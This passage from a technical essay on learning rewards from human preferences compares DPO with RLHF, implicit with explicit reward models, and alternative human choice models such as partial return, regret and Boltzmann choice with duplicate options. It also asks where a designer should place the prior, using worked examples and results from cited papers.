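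If almost all the comparisons are between the good and poor responses, DPO learns that the good one is worth 1 more than the poor one and, with τ at 1, sets θ to 1, which makes the best response the least likely. The table shows the results for each kind of comparison with unlimited data.

| Training | Good | Best | Poor | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly good against poor | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
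| DPO, mostly good against best | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| DPO, mostly best against poor | 2% | 87% | 12% | 2.75 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

An explicit reward model with three free numbers would learn the true rewards from any of these datasets, as long as each included some comparisons of every pair. RLHF would then produce the policy in the last row. DPO gets a higher average reward in the row above, but only by moving so far from the reference that the added penalty outweighs the gain in reward.

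The difference arises because the explicit reward model can express rewards that DPO's implicit one cannot. If the explicit model were also limited to rewards of θ, −θ and 0, it too would rank the good response first after training on mostly good-against-poor comparisons, and RLHF would end at the same θ as DPO.

Gopalan and colleagues propose fixing this with AuxDPO, which gives each response in the training data an extra adjustable number. A penalty steers these numbers towards changes in reward that would not affect the best RLHF policy, so they can account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. In one test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general chat comparisons and then gave it multiple-choice exam questions. It answered 39% correctly with AuxDPO and 27% with DPO, compared with 25% before training. The extra numbers may help for other reasons,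 so this is only indirect evidence that DPO scored lower because of limits on what the policy could express.

### What training adds when data are limited

Comparisons cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so many settings of a network's parameters fit them equally well but give different results on other responses. The setting a developer gets depends on the path training takes through the possible settings. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

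Suppose we can infer from the data only that someone values tea one unit more than coffee. One program adjusts the two values directly, starting from zero. Raising tea's value and lowering coffee's reduce the error equally, so the program does both and ends with tea at 0.5 and coffee at −0.5. Another program adjusts tea's value and the difference between the two values, also starting from zero. Only the difference affects the error, so this program ends with tea at 0 and coffee at −1. Both programs fit the data perfectly, and neither contains an explicit prior.

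With squared error and a linear model like this one, gradient descent ends at the solution closest to where it started. That solution is also the MAP estimate under a normal prior centred on the starting point when the data have negligible noise. Training therefore acts like a prior on the parameters it adjusts, and its effect depends on the parameterization, as an explicit penalty's does. Large networks are not linear, so the correspondence is looser, but the way a developer writes the reward can still affect what the network infers about responses that were not in its training data.

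### The same data in two kinds of reward model

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing only how the reward is computed. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same comparisons and loss. They repeated each run with three random seeds, which gave 18 matched pairs.

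Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses to general chat prompts. Both kinds ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly. The researchers then measured how often each ranked new pairs correctly, where guessing would score 50%. They also had GPT-4.1 reword the test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. In the table, a tie means that the two accuracies were within one percentage point of each other.

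| Test | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy | Explicit wins | Ties | Implicit wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chat prompts | 75.2% | 64.6% | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Reworded | 68.7% | 57.9% | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Maths (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4% | 83.0% | 0 | 5 | 13 |

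The explicit models did better when the responses resembled the training data in meaning but used different words. On new subjects, the implicit models did as well or better, and their lead on one of the maths tests was larger than any lead the explicit models had.

That result reversed when Razin and colleagues trained the models on 1,000 comparisons from RewardMATH instead. The explicit models then ranked 98.8% of the RewardBench maths pairs correctly, and the implicit ones only 51.5%. The implicit models still did better on code, by 74.0% to 60.4%, and both scored about 97% on new RewardMATH problems. Which form is more accurate therefore depends on how the new responses differ from the ones in training.

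Comparisons of published models are harder to interpret. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, an implicit model from the Llama 8B family scored 55.4 on average and an explicit one scored 64.7. But their developers trained them on different data, so the gap could have causes other than the parameterization.

### Why rewording hurts the implicit model

Razin and colleagues explain the gap by working out how one training step on a comparison changes the reward of some other response. A language model turns the text it has read into a list of numbers, its hidden representation h, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. To keep the mathematics manageable, Razin and colleagues assume that training changes only the last layer and leaves the representations fixed. For an explicit model, the change in reward is then proportional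 to

h_new · (h⁺ − h⁻)

A new response gains reward if its representation is closer in direction to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. The reward depends on the words only through the representation, so learning that "yes" is a good answer also raises the reward of "certainly", which has a similar representation.

The corresponding formula for an implicit model compares the two responses token by token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each pair of tokens has its own coefficient, which is positive when the tokens are the same but can be negative when they differ, especially if each would have been a likely choice in the other's place. This happens because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so making "yes" more likely takes probability away from "certainly". Training can therefore lower the reward of a response that means the same as the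 chosen one.

Razin and colleagues prove that, for single-token responses, the implicit model learns nothing about how to rank unseen tokens. When training compares "yes" with "no" after the same prompt, the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 affects both equally and cancels, so training changes only the output weights for those two tokens. The relative reward of "certainly" and "nope" therefore does not change, and the model's accuracy on such pairs is 50%. The explicit model can rank them correctly if its representations separate agreement from disagreement.

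An experiment with longer responses gave a more extreme result. Razin and colleagues showed models a statement and trained them to prefer agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", to disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". Both kinds of model ranked these responses perfectly, even for new statements. When the responses were reworded, as in "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%, far below chance. The implicit models almost always preferred disagreement when the wording was new. Training changed every layer in this experiment, so the effect doesn't depend on holding the representations fixed.

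Explicit and implicit models differ in two other ways. The implicit reward uses the representations at every point in the response, not just the last one, and it subtracts the reference model's log-probability. When Razin and colleagues built an explicit model that uses all the representations and an implicit one without a reference model, the pattern of results stayed the same.

### Is judging a response easier than writing one?

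Swamy and colleagues offer a different explanation for why RLHF often produces better language models than DPO. For many tasks, checking an answer is simpler than producing one. In a maze, for example, the reward can be described as reaching the exit without crossing a wall, but the policy has to specify a direction at every junction. If networks tend to learn simple functions first, a network that learns rewards will favour simple rewards. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all policies.

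This is again a choice between rewards and Q-values. When a language model writes a response, the state is the text so far and each action adds a token. The model's scores for the next token act as Q-values, apart from a constant for each state. As in the two rooms, Q-values give a policy almost directly, but computing Q-values from rewards takes much more work. Swamy and colleagues therefore argue that DPO learns something closer to a Q-function, which can be much more complicated than the reward.

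They tested this on summaries of online posts, using the same training method throughout. One version of each model trained directly on human comparisons. The other generated 25 summaries for each prompt, ranked them with an explicit reward model fitted to the same comparisons, and trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o judged the results. The version with the reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, however much of the data they used, although it had no extra human judgements. Adding prompts nearly tripled the training set but hardly improved the win rate further, so the extra generated data does not seem to be the main reason for the gain.

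If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two such cases. They first limited summaries to two words, which makes writing easier. They then scored longer summaries by how many of their words appeared, in order, in a summary written by a person. This makes judging harder, because the reward model can't score a summary accurately without information about what the person wrote. Another round of training with a reward model improved the DPO model by at most about one percentage point in the first case and did not improve it in the second.

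Razin and colleagues tested whether the same idea explains the accuracy of reward models. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but finding one in a large network is believed to be very hard. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 1,000 networks of ten points, each paired with one correct and one incorrect route. On new networks, the implicit model picked the correct route 99.3% of the time and the explicit one 98.0%. When asked to write a cycle, the implicit model never produced a correct one.

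An implicit reward model can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still almost never write a correct answer, because its reward depends on the ratio of its own probability for an answer to the reference model's. If the reference model gives correct answers a total probability of one in a billion, the implicit model can raise this to less than three in a billion and still reward each correct answer more than every incorrect one by a margin of τ.

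The two papers are compatible because they measure different things. The Hamiltonian test shows that an implicit reward model can be accurate even when writing is hard, so Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis is a poor explanation for the accuracy gap. The hypothesis may still explain why RLHF produces better language models, as Razin and colleagues accept, though they suggest that dependence on particular words could be another cause. The two-word summaries are some evidence that word dependence isn't the only cause, because RLHF's advantage nearly vanished even though two words leave plenty of room for synonyms.

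### What a reward model inherits from its starting point

Razin and colleagues started both kinds of reward model from the same language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the starting model changes, using ten leading explicit reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models. An earlier study had used such models to score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, favoured "Freedom".

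Christian and colleagues used 54 versions of the question and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "success" and "ability"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "family" and "friendship"). The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing instead of the best, as one would expect if the scores reflect values and not just a liking for certain words.

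The original language models had the same leanings before anyone turned them into reward models. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that a small Llama model and a small Gemma model gave to these words, and found the same pattern in both the versions trained to follow instructions and the earlier versions trained only to predict text. They also compared the two families using the DPO formula, in which the log-ratio of any two language models' probabilities is the implicit reward that would turn one into the other. Rare tokens can have enormous log-ratios, so they weighted each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. In all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, the weighted reward for turning Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

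They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical settings. With 77,000 comparisons from one dataset, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. With another dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000 and needed about 100,000 to largely close the gap. A third family, Alibaba's Qwen, leaned even further towards communion than Gemma, and still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Some published reward models still showed a large gap between Llama and Gemma after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their developers had added a penalty that preserves the original model's ability to write, which may also have preserved its leanings. These results cover one-word answers and two kinds of value, so other values could require quite different amounts of data.

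The starting point and the parameterization both affect what the data leave undetermined. The starting point sets the values from which training departs, and the parameterization determines which departures are small. In the tea and coffee example, the first program starts with both values at zero and ends at 0.5 and −0.5. If it started with both at 2, it would end at 2.5 and 1.5. Christian and colleagues changed the starting point and kept the explicit form of the reward, while Razin and colleagues kept the starting point and changed the form of the reward.

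In RLHF, the starting model can usually influence the result in two ways, because developers often build the reward model from the same language model that they use as the reference. Its tendencies can then affect both the rewards and the probabilities that those rewards multiply. Weakening the penalty reduces the influence of the reference, but the policy then follows the reward model more closely, including any tendencies that the reward model inherited.

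## Do assumptions about how people choose hide the same kind of decision?

Most of the comparisons so far changed the prior and kept the likelihood fixed. But the likelihood also depends on the designer's decisions. The Boltzmann formula turns scores into probabilities, and the designer has to decide what the scores measure and which options to list. Both decisions can change the inferred rewards, and more data of the same kind doesn't correct those changes.

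### Three readings of one preference

Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs often show people two short segments of behaviour and ask which is better. The program gives each segment a score and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three scores:

- **Partial return** is the total reward collected during the segment.
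- **Bootstrapped return** is the partial return plus the value of the state where the segment ends, which is the reward the person expects to follow.
- **Cumulative advantage** is the sum of the advantages of the actions taken, so it measures how far they fall short of the best available ones.

These scores can rank the same segments in three different orders. One example is the person in the two rooms who gets a reward of 1 for staying in A and nothing for any other press. For this person, being in A is worth 10 and being in B is worth 9. The table shows the scores for three segments of two presses each, with the same discounting as before.

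| Segment | Partial return | Bootstrapped return | Cumulative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A, then leave | 1 | 8.29 | −1.71 |
| Move to A, then stay | 0.9 | 9 | 0 |
| Stay in B, then move to A | 0 | 8.1 | −0.9 |

Partial return favours staying in A and then leaving, because the reward comes on the first press. Bootstrapped return favours moving to A and staying, because more reward will follow. Cumulative advantage also ranks moving to A and staying highest, but it ranks staying in A and then leaving last, because leaving A is the biggest mistake in the table. The probability that the person prefers staying in A and then leaving to staying in B and then moving to A is 73% under partial return, 55% under bootstrapped return and 31% under cumulative advantage.

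When moves are deterministic, the cumulative advantage is the bootstrapped return minus the value of the starting state, so the two scores agree about segments that start in the same state. If both segments also finish the task, no reward follows, so all three scores agree. The distinction between the scores matters most when people judge unfinished behaviour.

### What people seem to report

The usual assumption is that people choose by partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes cumulative advantage instead, expressed as its negative, regret. In one of the paper's examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape is penalised, so partial return favours the car that is about to crash. Knox and colleagues also collected people's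 judgements about a delivery vehicle on a grid. Cumulative advantage predicted these better than partial return did, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies.

They also show that judgements based on partial return can leave out information the program needs. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to bring a win or lose 10, and the safe alternative brings 0. Someone who judges by partial return and never makes mistakes prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But the gamble is only worth taking if the win is worth more than 10. Someone who judges by advantage prefers the gamble, even when it loses, exactly when it was worth taking. The earlier result that short comparisons can determine every reward does not conflict with this, because it relies on people making Boltzmann mistakes.

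A designer can also try to make people's judgements fit the assumed score. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the rewards in the delivery task and trained some to judge by partial return and others by regret. Both groups' judgements fitted the intended score better than those of an untrained group. When people moved to a different task, the training still had an effect for partial return but not for regret, which is harder to calculate. Changing only the question people were asked improved the fit for some scores in some settings. People's answers therefore depend partly on the instructions, even when their rewards stay the same.

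Researchers have not settled on one score. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats partial return and regret as the two mainstream options, and *SP3O* (2026) uses a score between them. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) considers language models that reason in steps and argues that people judge an unfinished attempt by where it seems to be heading.

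### Mistaking advantage for reward

A program that learns from people's preferences between segments fits a number to each action so that the sums over each segment predict those preferences. These numbers are rewards if people judge segments by partial return, and advantages if they judge by cumulative advantage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when people judge by advantage but the program treats the numbers as rewards.

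With unlimited data, the mistake does no harm in the original environment. The advantages are the true rewards after potential shaping with each state's value as its potential, so the best actions stay the same.

In the two rooms, the mistake matters once the electrician swaps the buttons in B. The person should now press green to reach A, which is worth 9 to them, while staying in B is worth nothing. But the program treats the button that was better under the old wiring as the one the person wants to press. It has learned a reward of −0.9 for green in B and 0 for red, so it keeps them in B.

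With limited data, the mistake can do harm even in the original environment. If all segments have the same length, adding a constant to every action's number changes none of the predictions, so the data do not determine that constant. An agent that treats the numbers as rewards can go round a loop forever if the loop's total is positive, or rush to finish if every loop's total is negative. Knox and colleagues compared this agent with one that picks the action with the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better. Extending the segments past the end of the task with zero-reward steps reduced the problem but did not remove it.

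The same paper suggests that developers of chat models may have been learning advantages all along. They train the model to give high-scoring replies, without adding up scores over the conversation. Ignoring later turns is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but an advantage already takes them into account.

### Separating goals from beliefs

Both bootstrapped return and cumulative advantage depend on what the person thinks will happen next, and the person may be wrong. Marklund and Van Roy imagine someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid but wrongly believes the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right. This person therefore prefers a segment in which the robot heads for the left edge. A program built on the assumptions that the person judges by advantage and knows how the grid works infers that they want the robot at the left edge.

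A program that assumes bootstrapped return learns two functions, a reward for each action and a value for each final state. A person's mistaken belief can then affect the learned values without changing the learned rewards. Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who had the same goal, but one believed the robot could pass through walls. The program recovered the same reward function from both, although it needed about 15,000 comparisons on a grid of only 25 squares to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards.

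They also worked out what happens when the program assumes the wrong score. The table shows whether unlimited data lead to a reward function that ranks policies as the person would.

| How the person judges | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes advantage | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advantage, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
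| Advantage, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption here. It includes partial return as the special case where every final state has a value of zero. But the "yes" answers for someone who judges by advantage hold only while the dynamics stay the same. In those cases, a program that assumes partial or bootstrapped return learns advantages as rewards, so it would still fail when the electrician rewires room B.

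The choice of segments also affects whether a program can separate rewards from values. If moves are deterministic and both segments in every pair start in the same state, the program can apply potential shaping to the rewards and subtract the same potential from the final values without changing any prediction. It therefore needs pairs that start in different states. Pairs that end in the same state also help, because the final values cancel. Marklund and Van Roy found that such pairs made learning faster, especially when the values were large.

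### Rewarding the means instead of the end

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly a policy can go wrong when values get mixed into the rewards. Their example has three states:

- **The common state** has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and arrives at the instrumental goal.
- **The instrumental goal** has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
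- **The terminal goal** has a large reward M, and the agent then returns to the common state.

Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/15. A full cycle takes 17 steps on average and brings a total reward of 19, or about 1.12 per step. Being at the instrumental goal is worth 16.8 more than being in the common state, because the agent is one step from the large reward. Being at the terminal goal is worth only slightly more, 18.9 above the common state.

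Suppose the learned reward is a weighted average of the true reward and the value. If value has a weight of 10%, the agent still does best by cycling. At 15%, it gets a learned reward of 1.66 per step by staying at the instrumental goal and only 1.26 by cycling, so it stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst any policy can do. If M is 1,000 and ε is 1/1,000, a weight of just over 0.2% is enough to make the agent stay. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed weight, however small, has this effect when M is large enough and ε is small enough.

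A common training method can reach a weight of 100%. Suppose people compare pairs of single moves from the same state and judge them by bootstrapped return. The reward for the starting state cancels, so their preferences depend only on the values of the two destinations. A program that assumes they judge by partial return attributes the difference in value to reward. With unlimited data that link all the states, it learns the value function plus a constant as its reward.

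Learning advantages would not cause this failure. Staying at the instrumental goal has an advantage of −2.12 when M is 20, so the agent would be penalized at every step it stayed. But a value is a sum of future rewards, and an agent that treats it as a reward can collect that sum again on every visit.

Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, and Marklund and colleagues both describe an agent that stopped at the top of the ladder and stayed there because its learned reward was high there. This is milder than the result in the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that learned rewards in real settings are unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value. Their result still gives reason to expect trouble in environments where the agent can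 reach the real goal only rarely but can linger just short of it.

### One path to the left, three to the right

Even if the designer knows how people score each option, the Boltzmann model also depends on how the designer lists the options. Suppose one path to a destination goes left around an obstacle and three nearly identical paths go right. If all four have the same reward, the model gives each a probability of 25%, so it predicts that people will go left a quarter of the time. If someone goes left half the time, the program has to explain this by a higher reward for the left path:

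exp(u) / (exp(u) + 3) = 1/2, so u = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

If the designer had listed one path on each side, the same behaviour would have implied no preference. The duplicate paths resemble the second red button in room A, but that button raised the prior probability that moving was best, while the paths change how the program interprets the data.

The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out the problem in 1960, and transport researchers call it the red-bus/blue-bus problem. In the example, a commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time. If the company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the model predicts that the commuter will take each option a third of the time, even though the new colour gives no reason to drive less. The prediction follows from independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that the ratio of two options' probabilities doesn't depend on what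 else is available. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) notes that people's choices also violate this assumption when someone adds a decoy that is clearly worse than an existing option.

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) tested how duplicate paths affect which way people go around an obstacle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% of participants went left. Among other participants, who saw three good paths on the right instead of one, 41% went left, while the Boltzmann model predicted 23%. Fitted to the 41% figure, the model would imply a preference of 0.73 for the left, although participants with one path on each side slightly favoured the right.

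Their alternative, LESS, divides each path's weight by its total similarity to the available paths:

P(path) ∝ exp(reward of path) / total similarity

Three identical paths then share the weight of one. LESS predicted that 47.5% would still go left, which was closer to the observed 41%, and the difference was not statistically significant. But only 37 people took part in this condition, and neither model predicted their preference for one of the three paths on the right.

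Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. The program could not list every path the arm could take, so it used random samples. With one demonstration at a time, LESS usually gave more consistent conclusions across small samples than the Boltzmann model, but it was less consistent when the researchers combined all 12 demonstrations. LESS also requires the designer to choose which features make two paths similar, much as the principle of indifference requires deciding which alternatives are alike.

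*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies a related problem, in which robots assume a different set of options from the one the person had. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) show in *RLHF and IIA* that duplicate answers can make a language model's training favor the kind of answer fewer people prefer. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another, and each person sees two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. The popular answers get 30% of the choices each and the unpopular one gets 40%. A standard reward model therefore gives the unpopular answer a higher reward, by ln(4/3), or about 0.29.

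Xu and colleagues reproduced this with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to a single question. Simulated judges picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. When each training question came with one answer from each model, the reward model chose the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When it came with three GPT-4 answers and one from GPT-3.5, accuracy fell below 50%.

Asking people to compare only two answers at a time avoids this reversal, but duplicates can still affect the learned reward. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that adding near-copies of an answer to a set of pairwise comparisons can substantially change the reward learned by the standard method with a penalty. They propose giving less weight to answers that resemble many others, similar to the correction in LESS.

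### When the options form a continuum

When a person can choose any speed, angle or route, the options are continuous. The Boltzmann model then gives a probability density proportional to the exponential of the reward, and a density depends on the coordinates used to describe the action.

Suppose someone drives 100 km at a steady speed between 50 and 100 km/h. The observer can describe this choice by the speed or by the journey time, which is between 60 and 120 minutes. If every option has the same reward, a Boltzmann model written in terms of speed predicts that half of all trips will be faster than 75 km/h. A model written in terms of time predicts only a third, because a trip at 75 km/h takes 80 minutes.

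Suppose the driver's speeds are spread evenly over the range. With β equal to 1, the program that uses speed infers no preference. Measured by time, the same trips are concentrated among the shorter journeys. The Jacobian between the two descriptions is proportional to the square of the speed, so the program that uses time infers a reward of 2 ln(speed), plus a constant. Under this reward, driving at 100 km/h is worth 1.39 more to the driver than driving at 50 km/h. Recording more trips would only increase the program's confidence in this result.

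Maximum likelihood doesn't protect against this, because applying the Boltzmann formula to a different description of the action makes a different model. LESS mostly moves the choice to the features. If its similarity measure is narrow, it spreads the probability of equally good options roughly evenly over the features, so the designer still has to choose speed or time as the feature.

A designer could instead specify a baseline, which is how people would choose if every option had the same reward, and multiply it by the exponential of the reward. In RLHF, the reference model is this baseline. Analysts who use the Jacobian to convert the baseline when they change coordinates will infer the same rewards. A baseline can also give two identical buses the same combined probability that one bus would have. But analysts cannot separate the baseline from the reward using choices alone, because doubling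 an option's baseline probability has the same effect on choices as adding ln 2 to its reward.

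## Is there a right place to put the prior?

Choices alone cannot show where the prior belongs, so people who favour a particular place have to argue from something else, such as what causes behaviour, what people can judge, or what is simplest.

### Rewards as the cause of behaviour

Most researchers put the prior on rewards because they expect rewards, like the cyclist's dislike of hills, to stay the same when circumstances change. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes this line to explain why engineers infer rewards.

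Michael Huemer's *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009) gives a more general argument that supports the same choice. Huemer wants to rescue the principle of indifference by applying it only to whatever explains everything else. Suppose someone draws a marble from a bag of red, blue and green ones, then turns a lamp on if the marble is red and off if it isn't. The marble determines the lamp, so each colour should get a probability of 1/3, which makes the probability that the lamp is on 1/3. Applying the principle directly to the lamp would give 1/2, which is a mistake.

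He applies the same rule to a drive like the earlier one, which an observer could describe by its speed or its travel time. Speed determines travel time, so the flat prior belongs on speed.

Huemer also considers a process with two possible outcomes, which could be someone pressing green or red. A flat prior over sequences of presses treats every sequence as equally likely, which makes each press independent of the others. The observer would therefore never learn anything, so even after four green presses in a row, the probability that the next is green would still be 1/2. Huemer thinks an underlying probability explains the sequence, so he puts the flat prior on that probability, which gives 5/6. If rewards in turn explain the probability, his rule puts the flat prior on the rewards instead.

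The rule's answer depends on what one thinks preferences are. Huemer accepts that anyone who sees laws of nature as mere summaries of events should treat sequences of events as equally likely. By the same logic, an economist who sees preferences as a summary of people's choices should put the flat prior on policies. And if rewards do cause behaviour, something else causes the rewards. In another of Huemer's examples, an artificial brain is in one of 4 million possible states, 100,000 of them painful, so he gives it a 2.5% probability of being in pain. A designer who followed this example would treat brain states as equally likely and derive the prior on rewards from them, but nobody knows how to do that. Huemer suggests using the most basic level one is aware of and reassigning the probabilities after discovering a deeper one. This is workable, but it makes the prior depend on how much neuroscience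 the designer knows.

### Do people have reward functions?

The argument from stability also assumes that people have a fairly fixed reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) collect evidence that casts doubt on this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The order of survey questions can change the values people report, and in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods.

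Habits are another difficulty. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a common test in animal research, in which the experimenter moves the water in a maze. If a rat soon stops going to the old place, researchers take this as evidence that it has a goal. If it keeps going there, its policy has stayed the same.

Even someone with clear, stable wishes may not have a reward function of the usual kind. Abel and Ho describe a theorem that, in any finite environment, there is some way of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no reward function can match if it depends only on the present situation. For example, suppose someone wants to press the same colour in both of the two rooms and doesn't mind which colour. Then staying put and keeping moving must both be better than settling in A or settling in B.

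Changing the button pressed in one room turns staying put or keeping moving into a way of settling. The person considers settling worse, so no single change improves on staying put or keeping moving, and both must be optimal. But then green and red are equally good in each room, so settling is optimal too, which contradicts what the person wants. A prior on these rewards therefore gives a person with these preferences zero probability, which no amount of data can raise. The designer could avoid this by including the colour of the last press in the state description, but would first have to think of doing so.

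Abel and Ho also report a later theorem that lists the axioms a person's preferences must satisfy for rewards to represent them. Some philosophers and economists reject one standard axiom, that people can compare any two outcomes.

Finally, a prior on rewards depends on how the designer describes them. Suppose one designer thinks that only the room where a press ends matters, and another thinks that only the button's colour matters. Each puts a standard normal prior on a single unknown weight. The first is certain that the person will settle in one of the two rooms, with a 50% probability for each. The second is certain that the person will either stay put or keep moving, also with a 50% probability for each. Both designers put the prior on rewards, but they assign different probabilities to every policy.

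### Policies and what observers can see

A prior on policies concerns something people can observe. A museum attendant who has watched thousands of visitors may know roughly how many turn left at the entrance, but have no idea what reward they get from it. If the attendant is wrong, a few days of counting will show it. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf add that it is more natural to state a belief about how close to optimal someone's behaviour is than to assume the Boltzmann formula.

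Abel and Ho give another argument for starting here, although they leave the question open. A reward of 7 has meaning only when someone uses the rewards to rank policies, and many reward functions give the same ranking. Abel and Ho compare these functions to an active and a passive sentence that describe the same event, and potential shaping to rewriting one sentence as the other. On this view, a prior on reward numbers assigns probabilities to different ways of writing the same thing.

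But reward functions that are interchangeable in one environment may not be in another. The two people from earlier press every button equally often, although only one of them is better off in A than in B. After the electrician swaps the buttons in B, the person who only likes staying in A does best by leaving B. The other person does best by staying there, which is worth 10 to them, while going to A is worth 9.1. The designer therefore still needs a prior on rewards given the policy.

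Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use a weighting over reward functions, which they describe as an arbitrary measure. For a finite list of candidates, they suggest weighting each one equally. This is the principle of indifference again, so listing a reward function twice would double its probability. They also assume that how far someone falls short of optimal is independent of the policy they follow. Under this assumption, someone who presses buttons at random is as likely to be nearly optimal as someone who always heads for the same room, which many designers would not believe.

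A prior on optimality also doesn't require starting from policies. In their other paper, which puts the prior on rewards, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis mention that a designer could use a prior on optimality instead of the Boltzmann formula. A prior on optimality may well be the more natural assumption, but that is a reason to change the likelihood, not to move the prior from rewards to policies.

### Q-values and their surroundings

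Q-values enter the Boltzmann formula directly, and getting rewards from them takes only a subtraction. Experts may also find Q-values easier to judge than rewards. A chess player can often tell that one move is much better than another without knowing which later positions make it better, and a commuter may have a firm opinion about a whole route but not about each street.

ValueWalk achieves the same saving in computation with a prior on rewards, so the saving is not a reason to put the prior on Q-values. Experts' judgements are a better argument for doing so, but they apply only to environments the experts know, because a Q-value combines what a person wants with where each action leads.

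Suppose a designer gives all the Q-values in the two rooms independent standard normal priors and keeps them when the wiring changes. In the original rooms, the implied reward for pressing green in B has a standard deviation of 0.81. After the electrician swaps the buttons in B, so that green leads to A, it rises to 1.25. If the electrician then adds a third button in A, the average implied reward for pressing green in B falls from −0.51 to −0.76, because the best of three Q-values tends to be higher than the best of two. Rewiring B and adding a button in A have therefore changed the designer's beliefs about how much the person likes a button in B, before anyone has pressed anything.

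The designer could adjust the prior on Q-values after each change to keep the implied rewards the same, but this amounts to putting a prior on rewards. The objection matters little if the environment never changes and the program only has to predict the person's behavior in it.

### Why not prefer the simplest explanation?

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. A designer could do the same with explanations of behaviour by giving those with longer descriptions lower prior probabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails when the program has to learn how the person plans as well as what they want.

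A person can be described by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases. Without any assumptions about the planner, we can't infer anything about the reward function from behaviour, because the planner could ignore its input and return the observed policy whatever the reward function is. The table gives five explanations for why someone might always settle in A.

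| How the person chooses | What the person wants |
|---|---|
| Settles in A whatever the rewards are | Nothing |
| Picks the press with the highest immediate reward | To press green in A and red in B |
| Picks the press with the lowest immediate reward | To avoid pressing green in A and red in B |
| Looks ahead and picks the best plan | To be in A |
| Looks ahead and picks the worst plan | To avoid being in A |

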